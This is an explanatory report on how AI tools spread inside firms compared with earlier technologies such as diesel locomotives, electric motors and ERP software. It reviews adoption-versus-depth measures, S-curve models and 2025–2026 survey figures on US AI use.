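# How AI spreads inside organisations, compared with earlier technologies, and what planners need to do

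## What it means for a technology to spread inside a firm

Diffusion is the process by which people and organisations take up a new technology or replace an older one with it. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches followed the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest. Diffusion is usually slow, but its speed varies a great deal. Hall (2004) notes in *Innovation and Diffusion* that clothes washers took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while video recorders took less than ten.

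Unlike a household that buys a washer, a firm can own a technology and hardly use it. This matters a good deal for generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI agent goes further by using other software to carry out a task with several steps. For example, a chat tool might draft a reply to an unhappy customer, while an agent might look up the order, issue the refund and send the reply.

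AI tools enter firms in several ways. An employee can paste a paragraph into a free web service to improve it, without the employer knowing. The employer can buy a licence that gives staff accounts the firm manages. The firm's programmers can also connect an AI model to the firm's own software. For example, an insurer's claims system could send each new claim to the model and file the summary it returns, so the clerks who read the summaries may never use a chatbot themselves.

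Use of a tool is employer-led when the employer chose, supplied or approved it, and worker-led when employees took it up themselves, with or without the employer's knowledge. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, calls these formal and informal diffusion. The route a tool takes into the firm also affects what researchers can count. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies, so it leaves out what those companies' employees do in personal accounts or with tools built in-house.

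Two groups of planners have to prepare for the spread of AI. Managers inside firms and public bodies decide how many licences to buy, whom to train and how many people to hire next year. Government officials plan for adoption across a whole economy, and know about individual firms mostly from surveys.

### Adoption and depth of use

Adoption is a firm's or worker's first use of a technology, however small. Depth of use is how much of their relevant work they then do with it. A law firm where one partner once asked Claude to shorten a letter has adopted generative AI, and so has a law firm that drafts every contract with it, but the second firm's depth of use is much greater.

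Between-firm diffusion is the rise over time in the share of firms that use a technology at all. Within-firm diffusion is the rise over time in depth of use inside the firms that have already adopted. (Economists also speak of the extensive and the intensive margin.) Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of output that the technology touches. Suppose 80% of firms use a technology, and each of them uses it for 10% of its output. If the firms are of equal size, the technology touches

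0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08,

or 8% of output. The 80% and the 8% are both correct, and someone who hears only one of them will get the wrong idea. They also leave very different room for growth. If the remaining fifth of firms adopted at the same depth, the total would rise from 8% to 10%. If the existing users went from 10% to 50% of their output, it would rise to 40%. Real firms differ in size, of course, so a careful calculation weights each firm by its output.

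It is easy to find out in a survey whether a firm has adopted a technology, but harder to measure how deeply the firm uses it. Researchers use whatever measures the data allow, such as the share of a firm's machines that embody the technology or the share of employees with a connection. Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman (2009), in *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK*, used answers from 8,173 enterprises about the year 2000 to measure how sophisticated their use was. They found that 83.2% of firms used the internet for business in some way, but only 25.6% traded through a website. The second figure is still a share of firms and not of work, so it probably overstates the true depth. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, found a similar gap for computer-controlled machine tools, measured in output. Stoneman (2018),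 in *The diffusion of innovations*, still complained that the literature neglects what happens after adoption.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study based on a US Census Bureau survey, distinguishes AI use by the firm as a whole, use in a business function such as marketing, and use by workers for particular tasks. Workers can use AI in a firm that has not adopted it, and a firm's adoption does not mean that its workers use AI for their own tasks.

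### The S-curve

Plot the share of users against time and the result is usually S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. Electric motors, for instance, supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898 and levelled off at around 90% some four decades later, according to Hall. The simplest equation with this shape is the logistic equation, which can describe a single firm as well as an industry:

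dm/dt = b m (1 − m)

Here m is the share of a firm's relevant work done with the technology, b is the speed, and dm/dt is how fast m grows per year. Growth is slow when m is close to zero, because there is little existing use to build on, and when m is close to one, because little work remains to convert. It is fastest at m = 0.5. With b = 0.5, a firm at 10% gains about 4.5 percentage points a year and a firm at 50% gains 12.5.

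How long does the whole climb take? Rearranging the equation shows that ln(m/(1 − m)) rises by exactly b each year. The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio of work done with the technology to work done without it. At 10% that ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. So going from 10% to 90% takes

ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b years,

which is 8.8 years at b = 0.5 and 4.4 years at b = 1. The economist Edwin Mansfield used this 10%-to-90% span as a measure of speed. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, found an average of nine years for American railways replacing steam locomotives with diesels, which corresponds to b of roughly 0.49.

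The span leaves out the long early phase. By the same arithmetic, going from 1% to 10% takes ln(11)/b years, or 4.8 years at b = 0.5. A manager who sees 3% after two years might conclude that the rollout has failed, even though the firm is on a curve that later reaches 90%.

The equation has two gaps. First, if m is zero it stays at zero, so somebody has to bring the technology in from outside. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) describes a common fix, which is to add a second channel, such as advertising, through which people can hear of the innovation without knowing a user. Second, the equation always runs to 100%, but the electric motor stopped at about 90%, presumably because other motors suited some specialised jobs better.

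Stoneman warns that a diffusion curve has a start date, a slope and a ceiling, and that a measurement at a single date cannot separate them. Suppose two firms both do 20% of their relevant work with AI today, but the slope, b, is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. In two years the slower firm will be at about 40% and the faster one at about 65%. A third firm, also at 20% today, might have a ceiling of 25% and be close to the end of its adoption.

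### Two explanations of slow spread

One classic explanation for why a useful technology takes years to spread is that knowledge has to pass from user to user. Economists call this the epidemic model because the same mathematics describes the spread of a contagious disease. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the share of people already using the technology, and the logistic equation follows. Non-users in this model have not yet learned what the technology does or how to use it, and they need not be reluctant to adopt it.

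Mansfield's model is the usual reference for this view, but it includes more than contagion. In the model, the probability that a firm introduces a technique rises with the proportion of firms already using it and with the technique's profitability, and falls with the size of the investment. Mansfield reasoned that, inside a firm, each step in conversion reduces uncertainty about the next.

The other classic answer is that firms differ in how much they gain from a technology, and each adopts it when the gain exceeds the cost. This is called the probit model, after a statistical method for analysing yes-or-no choices. Suppose a tool is worth about $200 per employee per year to most firms, and far more or less to a few. At a price of $350, only a few firms buy it. As the price falls past $200, most firms buy it within a short time, and the rest follow later. Adoption therefore also follows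 an S-curve in this model, even if every firm is fully informed from the first day.

The same reasoning applies to depth. In the model of Battisti and colleagues, a firm keeps extending its use until the gain from one more unit no longer covers the cost. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a generative AI tool. In its model, using the tool mainly takes up the worker's attention, because the worker has to supervise the output. Below one level of capability, the worker does best to ignore the tool, and above a higher level, to use it fully. Between the two, partial use is best. If that is right, a firm at 10% depth may be at the right level until the tool improves, rather than lagging.

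There is evidence for both explanations, learning and profitability. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, modelled American tractors between 1910 and 1960 and could account for their slow adoption without any barrier to information, given the right driving forces, such as input prices and the quality of the machines. *Competitive Diffusion*, a paper about diesel locomotives, instead attributes slow adoption to informational barriers between firms that are costly to overcome. Battisti and colleagues judge that learning explains at most part of the spread within firms and that profitability explains it better, although they base this on earlier work by members of the same team. Stoneman had already put both into one model in *Intra-Firm Diffusion, Learning and Profitability* (1978). In that model, the diffusion curve depends on how the manager learns if profitability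 is constant, while the speed of diffusion depends on how quickly the gains rise if profitability changes.

Both mechanisms produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone is not evidence for either. According to Young, the proportional growth rate of use under contagion falls all the way along the curve, however much the adopters differ. A period in which percentage growth speeds up is therefore a sign of something besides contagion, such as a fall in price or a better product.

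Training and demonstrations should speed up adoption where people don't know enough about the technology, but where the gain from using it is too small, they will mostly annoy people, and a cheaper or better tool would do more. Uncertainty is a partly separate reason to delay. Hall notes that firms choose between adopting now and adopting later, and a firm that cannot recover its costs has reason to wait while the benefits are uncertain. A monthly AI licence costs little to try or drop, so adoption ought to be quick, but also less permanent than it was for electric motors.

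### What a firm has to add

In market-led adoption, a firm buys a finished product for a known job and needs little else, so price, quality and competition between sellers determine how quickly the product spreads. A delivery company that buys tablets so its drivers can collect signatures, for example, only needs them to be good enough and cheap enough. Stoneman observes that tablets priced well below Apple's widened ownership despite their lower quality.

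A general purpose technology is harder to buy in this way. It has uses in most industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, give the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and computers as the example of their own time. Generative AI is a plausible candidate, since lawyers, programmers and teachers can all use the same model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that if the makers and users of such a technology deal with each other only as sellers and buyers, both sides will innovate "too little, too late".

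Users of a new technology must make complementary investments, which means spending on the skills, data, software, management and new procedures it needs before it pays. Hall cites Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of a computer information system built on networked PCs was about ten times the cost of the hardware, so a firm with $100,000 of machines should have expected to spend around $1 million in total. That ratio may not hold for AI, since a chat tool needs no server room, but the kinds of spending are similar. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, list training, workflow adjustments and new technology investments among the changes that the US Census Bureau now asks firms about. Because firms spend this money before they see the return, measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity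 J-curve.

A firm cannot buy everything it needs to use a new technology, because some of the necessary procedures do not exist yet. Co-invention is the work users do to invent these procedures and find new uses for the technology. The internet made online shops possible, but retailers still had to work out how to run one. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) describes co-invention as potentially complex and uncertain, and as a possible bottleneck in technical progress. For AI, much of this work starts with the mapping problem, which is the difficulty a firm has in finding where AI creates value in its own production. A bank with 10,000 licences may not know whether the tool is worth more in its call centre or its compliance department, and the company that sold the licences probably does not know either.

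## How earlier technologies spread inside firms

Firms have faced versions of the mapping problem before, and for a few older technologies, records cover the whole path from first purchase to routine use. The evidence is uneven, though. Published statistics give the number of locomotives on large American railways year by year, but nobody kept a comparable count of spreadsheets.

### Diesel locomotives on American railways

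Diesel locomotives seem easy to adopt because they pull the same trains over the same track as steam engines, and a railway can buy one at a time. Senior railway managers made the decision, usually in stages. According to Invention & Technology's *The Diesel Revolution*, railways first used diesels to shunt cars in yards, then from 1934 for fast passenger trains, and from 1941 for main-line freight. On the first main-line freight run, from Chicago to Los Angeles, the Santa Fe railway's diesel made five stops. A steam-hauled train on the same route needed at least thirty-five stops for fuel or water and nine changes of engine.

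In 1941 American railways had 41,911 steam locomotives and 1,517 diesels in service. By 1961 they had 210 steam locomotives and 30,123 diesels. Diesels went from 3.5% of the combined total to more than 99%, and the total fell by 30%, probably in large part because one diesel could do the work of more than one steam locomotive.

Those figures cover the whole industry. Mansfield looked inside thirty randomly chosen railway systems. They took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% diesel, but six needed only three or four years and three needed fourteen or more. Mansfield noted that counting the locomotives a railway owned was a crude measure. When he used figures on how railways ran their freight service, the differences were smaller but still considerable.

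To explain them, Mansfield calculated what share of the remaining places for diesels each railway filled each year. If one diesel replaced two steam engines, a railway with 400 steam engines would need 200 diesels. If it already had 50 and bought 30 more this year, it filled 30 of 150 open places, or 20%. Mansfield expected this share to be higher where diesels earned a better return and where the railway had cash to spare. He expected small railways to move faster than large ones, partly because running two kinds of engine side by side is expensive on a small system. He also expected railways that started late to convert faster, since they could learn from the others.

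Together these factors explained about 70% of the variation between railways, but some estimates were much more certain than others. The estimate for a late start was six times its standard error, and the one for ready cash was about three times. The estimate for profitability was less than twice its standard error, and the one for size was barely larger than its own. Mansfield also had to measure profitability crudely, by asking each railway how quickly its diesels had paid for themselves.

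The result for late starters suggests that a firm that lets others go first may lose little if it can then convert in four years instead of twelve. Railways that started late may have converted faster because they learned from others, but they probably also bought better diesels. In *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, a later assessment of Mansfield's work, Metcalfe points out that suppliers usually improve a product while it spreads, and that makers of the older technology may improve theirs as well.

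Railways went on ordering new steam locomotives long after the diesel had come into use, as Jovanovic and MacDonald stress in *Competitive Diffusion*. The thermal efficiency of steam engines, which is the share of the fuel's energy that does useful work, rose from about 5% to about 10% in the 1920s, but a diesel's was 33 to 40%. The age of a railway's equipment cannot explain the new orders by itself, because a railway with a young steam fleet could run it until it wore out without buying more steam engines. Jovanovic and MacDonald take the orders as a sign of informational barriers between railways, but there were also more ordinary motives. Many railways owned coal mines, and they all had workshops and skilled staff that were of little use for anything except steam.

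Much of what had to change was in the workshops. Steam engines needed coal and water stations, ash handling, and shops that made most new parts to order, while diesels used standard parts that the railway bought. Boilermakers and steamfitters lost their trades, and experienced master mechanics had to relearn their jobs. Some railways planned for this in detail. EMD (1947), the locomotive division of General Motors, allowed for the maintenance facilities that diesels would need in its study of converting a Union Pacific line, and the railway asked for further work on where to send its steam engines.

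Work rules changed much more slowly than locomotives. Under union agreements, a train crew's paid day was eight hours or a hundred miles, and anything beyond that earned extra. If a diesel covered 480 miles in eight hours, the railway had to pay the engineer for 4.8 days or change crews four times along the way. Union rules also covered the fireman, who tended the boiler on a steam engine but had no clear function on a diesel. In 1937 the railways agreed to put a fireman on every diesel, which then affected only nine trains besides the yard engines. They did not win the right to drop the rule until 1963, years after nearly all the major railways had replaced their main-line steam engines, and legal fights continued after that. The railways would presumably have bargained harder in 1937 if they had foreseen how quickly diesels would spread.

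### Electric motors in factories

Factory owners and their engineers decided when to electrify, and for a long time they bought motors to do the same job as the steam engine. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was running, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. Factories also had many floors, arranged around the central engine, according to a History News Network article on the economic historian Paul David.

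Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts as they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This was reasonable because the mill could now draw power from a dam upriver and only had to modify the front end of a system that everyone there understood. Some plants never went further, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

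From the 1890s, some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each, and could shut down any section that was idle. A few manufacturers adopted unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts.

Unit drive was not obviously a good buy. Each motor had to cope with the peak load of its own machine, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor that drove the same machines as a group. The energy savings from electrification were also modest. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, according to Devine, but the fuel for generating power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was

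0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075,

or less than 1% of total cost.

The larger gain came from moving the machines. Without shafts overhead, a factory could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building, and change the layout without stopping everything else. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and said that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from manufacturers who were pleased with their motors, and they were not controlled comparisons. Still, the gap between 20% and 0.75% would remain even if the reports were heavily exaggerated. The motor companies had not foreseen this gain. An engineer at one of them recalled winning customers by promising lower coal bills, and said that the customers then found savings nobody had promised.

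These findings took decades to spread. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and close to 80% in 1929. These shares overstate how far factories had reorganised, because they count a motor that turns an old line shaft the same as a motor on a single machine. By 1904 most engineers already expected unit drive to prevail over group drive for large tools, yet manufacturers were still defending group drive in 1926.

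Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this history famous among economists. Firms had by then spent heavily on computers for years, but economists could find little effect on national productivity. David replied that someone looking for the effects of electricity in 1900 would have been just as disappointed. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes his figure that only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the bulb. An earlier version of David's paper, *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), calls the change from one system to another path-dependent, meaning that its course depends on what was there before.

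David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to existing plants that still ran well on shafts and belts, which made it unprofitable to replace them early. Electricity from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the 1920s, when investment was high, firms built new single-storey plants around unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor. American manufacturing output per unit of combined capital and labour grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades.

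There are two good reasons to think the new layouts contributed to this surge. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something most manufacturers shared, not a handful of separate inventions. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise, and it rose more in industries that had electrified more, which fits with factories getting more out of the same machines. But manufacturers also shared a sharp rise in wages. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after adjusting for prices, industrial workers earned 50 to 70% more per hour after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave firms new reasons to save labour and hold on to good workers. David and Wright believe the two developments together caused the surge, and it would be hard to say how much of the 5% each contributed.

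### Computer-controlled machine tools in Britain

A computerised numerically controlled (CNC) machine tool cuts metal by following a program, where a machinist would otherwise guide the cut by hand. The firm's managers decide whether to buy CNC machines, and they can buy them one at a time. The firm needs people who can write and check programs, and a workshop that schedules jobs to keep an expensive machine busy. It does not need a new building, and an engineering firm can put one CNC machine beside twenty ordinary lathes without buying more.

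Many firms seem to have done roughly this, which would explain why Battisti and Stoneman found a gap between ownership and output in British metalworking and engineering many years after the first use of CNC tools. Projecting backwards from later data, they also estimated that depth of use had trailed the spread between firms over the whole period. This reconstruction is weaker evidence than Mansfield's yearly counts of locomotives because it depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve, but the gap at the end of the period does not depend on the reconstruction.

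Railways switched almost entirely to diesels, while engineering firms moved only part of their work to CNC machines. One likely reason is the cost of keeping the old technology alongside the new. A railway with ten steam engines left still needs coal, water, boilermakers and a shop that can make parts, so each remaining engine becomes more expensive as the others go. An old lathe costs almost nothing to keep between simple jobs. If this explanation is right, a firm can stay at partial use for a long time without anybody having made a mistake, and managers who want to predict where use will settle should look at what the old method costs to keep.

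### Computers in large firms

By the 1980s most large firms ran their payrolls, orders and accounts on large central computers called mainframes. Then a cheaper design called client/server became available, in which desktop computers share the work with smaller central machines over a network. A firm's computing department usually chose between the two. The new hardware was attractive, but the department could not simply move its old programs across, because staff had written them over many years to fit how the firm worked, and other departments had built their routines around them.

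Bresnahan and Greenstein studied the move from mainframes to client/server systems in large American computing sites. The sites that switched early tended to have simple or technical uses, such as engineering calculations, which were easy to move. Sites with complicated business systems held back, even where they arguably had the most to gain. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that the pace depended more on the cost of co-invention than on the price of the machines. Co-invention included developing new procedures, rewriting programs and running both systems during the change. They inferred its cost mostly from which sites delayed, because firms don't record it separately. Some of the firms that waited may have been happy with their mainframes.

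Internet use shows a similar divide between simple and demanding uses. In the British survey from 2000 that Battisti and colleagues used, the share of firms with any business use of the internet, which could be a single web search, ranged from 71.2% to 94.9% across industries and firm sizes. The share that bought or sold over the web ranged from 11% to 32.3%, a nearly threefold difference, compared with a gap of about a third in basic use. Larger firms, firms with more skilled staff and firms that were innovating in other ways made more advanced use of the internet. Battisti and colleagues had data for only one year, so they could not track firms moving from basic to advanced use.

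Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, combined data on several hundred large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work. Firms with more computing also tended to give more decisions to teams and front-line staff, and to employ more educated people. Computing and decentralised work were worth more together than the sum of what each was worth alone, which makes them what economists call complements. A firm may therefore gain little if it buys computers but still sends every decision up to a manager, or if it lets staff decide but gives them no information.

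The survey recorded the organisation of work only once, in the mid-1990s, so it cannot show whether computers led firms to decentralise, firms that were already decentralised had more use for computers, or good managers both decentralised and adopted computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) offers a better test of the role of management. It compares establishments in Europe owned by American multinationals with others in the same countries and industries, which rules out explanations such as national regulation or local demand.

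Raffaella Sadun, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, summarises the result in IESE Insight's *How to put AI to work in your organization*. The American multinationals got twice the productivity return on their IT investment that domestic firms got. She attributes the difference to management practices, in particular structured ways of hiring, promoting, rewarding and assessing people. The paper also followed establishments through takeovers. Those that American multinationals bought went on to get more out of their computers, but those that other multinationals bought did not. This makes it much harder to attribute the result to American companies owning better establishments to begin with, though they could still have been better at spotting places with untapped potential.

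### Was earlier office software market-led?

One argument that AI spreads in a new way is that earlier software was market-led. How accurate is that?

The market-led story fits spreadsheets fairly well. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in 1979, and Lotus 1-2-3 followed for the IBM PC in 1983. Accountants and planners had long done the same job on ruled paper, so nobody had to explain to them what the program was for. A department could afford it from its ordinary budget, and the buyer benefited the same afternoon, when changing one figure updated the whole table. Competition also fits the story, since Lotus 1-2-3 displaced VisiCalc and Microsoft's Excel later displaced Lotus.

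However, the people who brought in spreadsheets were often not in charge of computing. Departments and individual employees bought personal computers themselves, sometimes to avoid a long wait for the computing department to write a report. The computing department then had to support machines it had not chosen. The evidence for this is mostly recollection and trade history, so it is hard to say what share of machines came in this way. These purchases are the closest precedent for worker-led use of AI, and they date back at least forty years. Individual users made deep use of spreadsheets almost at once, but firms' procedures changed little. Departments could now bring different figures for the same thing to the same meeting.

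Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems are close to the opposite. An ERP system runs a firm's finance, purchasing, stock and personnel records on one shared database, so that a sale in one office updates the stock count and the accounts everywhere. The German company SAP sold the best-known example in the 1990s. Top management had to choose an ERP system, because no single department could. SAP's software came already written, but it was built around particular ways of handling orders and closing the books, so the buyer had to change its procedures to match or pay consultants to modify the system.

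Installing an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system could go badly. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, reported that Dow Chemical had spent seven years and close to half a billion dollars on a mainframe version, then decided to start again on a client/server one. Business magazines report the dramatic cases, so Dow is not a typical buyer. Once an ERP system went live, though, use deepened quickly, because the firm switched off the old systems and staff had no other way to enter an order. Unlike with machine tools, the slow and expensive part came before the first day of use.

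Lotus Notes let people in different offices share documents, discussions and databases, and a firm could install it without redesigning anything. Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied its arrival in one office of a large consultancy. The firm's head of information technology had bought it for everyone, hoping that consultants would pool what they knew, but most did not. They had little training and saw Notes as a variation on tools they already used, such as e-mail. They billed their hours to clients and could not bill time spent learning Notes. They also competed for promotion, and those who failed to rise had to leave, so sharing expertise helped their rivals. Technical support staff did not compete in this way, and they shared more.

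Orlikowski studied one office in its early months with Notes, and the consultants there may have taken to it later. But the consultants and support staff had the same software and the same employer, which suggests that the difference between them came from incentives. A better version of Notes would probably not have helped much. Notes sold very well, and IBM paid $3.5 billion for Lotus in 1995, largely to get it.

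Firms can buy software without putting it to real use. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) compared the share of firms that had acquired a technology with the share that had deployed it over time, and called the difference the assimilation gap. If 50% of firms have bought a tool after five years and 15% have deployed it, the gap is 35 percentage points, and a forecast of use based on sales will be far too high.

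Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap for three kinds of software that computing departments bought for their own programmers. It was moderate for relational databases and for fourth-generation programming languages, which were meant to let programmers write less code. It was very large for CASE tools, which were supposed to automate much of the design of software. They had predicted large gaps for products that take a lot of knowledge to use and that become more valuable as others adopt them, which gives firms a reason to buy early and bet on the future standard. A CASE tool required a team to change how it designed programs as well as learn the tool. The buyers were software professionals, so lack of technical ability does not explain much of the gap.

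The market-led account is therefore right more often about what firms buy than about whether people use it. Price and competition between sellers largely explain which spreadsheet won. They explain much less about why firms shelved CASE tools or why consultants ignored Notes, because in those cases the firm already had the product but still needed a change that no vendor could sell.

### The earlier technologies compared

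The last column of the table allows only rough comparison between the cases because it mixes different measures. Researchers counted locomotives for the railways and horsepower for the factories, and there is no count of use over time for most of the software. Cost is relative to the size of the buyer, so an ERP system for a multinational and a motor for a small workshop can both be expensive.

| Technology | Who brought it in | Up-front cost | Reorganisation needed | Time to deep use |
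|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel locomotives | Railway management | High | New repair shops, trades and work rules | Nine years on average from 10% to 90% of the fleet, with a range from three to more than fourteen |
| Electric motors | Factory owners and engineers | High, above all where an old plant still worked | New factory layouts | About 45 years from first use to nearly 80% of power |
| CNC machine tools | Managers, one machine at a time | High per machine | Programming skills and new scheduling | Still partial many years after first use |
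| Client/server computing | Computing departments | Moderate for hardware, high for co-invention | Rewritten programs and new procedures | Quick for simple uses, slow for complex business systems |
| Personal computers and spreadsheets | Departments and individual staff | Low | Little at first | Almost immediate for the individual user |
| ERP systems | Top management | Very high | Common procedures across the firm | Often years of preparation, then quick |
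| Lotus Notes in a consultancy | Head of information technology | Moderate | Time to learn and rewards for sharing | Not reached in the months studied |
| CASE tools | Computing departments | Moderate | A new way to design software | Never reached in many firms that bought them |

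## How far AI has spread, and why the figures disagree

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the US Census Bureau began counting the firms that use AI, whereas nobody kept a running count of spreadsheet use. Other researchers have since surveyed executives and workers, with very different results. At the end of 2025, AI use among American firms was 18% by one count and 78% by another, so a planner who uses the wrong one as a benchmark will be off by a factor of about four.

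### The Census Bureau's count of firms

The bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, drawn from all American employers outside farming. The bureau splits the sample into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so it surveys each business once every twelve weeks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it added a long set of questions about AI. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses responded, or roughly one in ten.

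Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the unweighted figure was 50 to 60%.

The bureau listed 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of them. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common. A typical adopter might be a furniture shop whose owner uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements.

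The bureau also asked whether workers used AI for their own tasks. They did in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it in any function. The range of tasks was also narrow. Of the firms where workers used AI, 65% reported three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing or editing.

Every round of the survey includes the basic question about AI use, so newer figures are available. Grundy and Breaux found that use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, and grew significantly only among firms with at least 20 employees. Growth then picked up. Kent Applied, a consultancy that tabulates each round, reports 17.3% for the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

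Single rounds bounce around, so it is better to average six in a row, which covers each of the six groups once. On the consultancy's figures, the average rose from 17.9% in the first six rounds to 23.3% in the six that ended on 4 October. The midpoints of the two periods are 36 weeks apart, or 0.69 years. If adoption follows the logistic equation, its speed is

b = (ln(0.233/0.767) − ln(0.179/0.821)) / 0.69 ≈ 0.48.

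At that speed, the share of firms using AI would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. That matches Mansfield's average for diesels, but probably by coincidence, since he measured conversion within each railway rather than adoption across firms. The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, and nobody yet knows what share will.

AI use still varies a good deal with firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, used the same kind of six-round average to 4 October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with up to four employees.

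Firms' own forecasts have become a useful guide to how many will be using AI six months later. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms expected with what they later reported, according to TechInformed. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, a little over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

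### Counts based on executives, workers and payments

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers who already took part in regular surveys run by the central banks in the first three countries and by Macquarie University in Australia. On average, 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

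The executives also said how much they used AI themselves. Of the total, 28% did not use it at all in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five. The researchers assigned 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours to the three groups of users and took the average:

0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5 = 1.45,

or about 1.5 hours a week. More than a third of those hours come from the 7% of heavy users, and the 7.5 is an assumption. If heavy users really averaged 15 hours, the result would be about 2 hours.

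More than 90% of executives reported that AI had not changed the number of people they employed over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. The Census Bureau surveyed a very different set of respondents and got nearly the same answer about jobs. In its latest supplement, 95.7% of answers were "no change", while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The two surveys differ fourfold on how many American firms use AI, but barely on whether it has changed headcount. AI could still have had a small effect, because an executive could hardly separate a 1% gain over three years from the effects of everything else that changed. The executives in the first survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

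Surveys of workers give figures between the two counts of firms. The best known, the Real-Time Population Survey, covers about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 online in each round. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board that compares several surveys, reports that 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 50% used AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

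Payment records do not depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which provides business cards and payment software, counts how many of its customers pay AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share at more than half in September 2026. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. Its figures also exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, and they count a firm with one cheap subscription the same as one with a contract worth millions.

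The table sets these figures side by side. All except the 69% are for the United States.

| Figure | What it counts | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| 32% | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| 25% | Firms, in the latest Census round | Two weeks to 1 Nov 2026 | Kent Applied |
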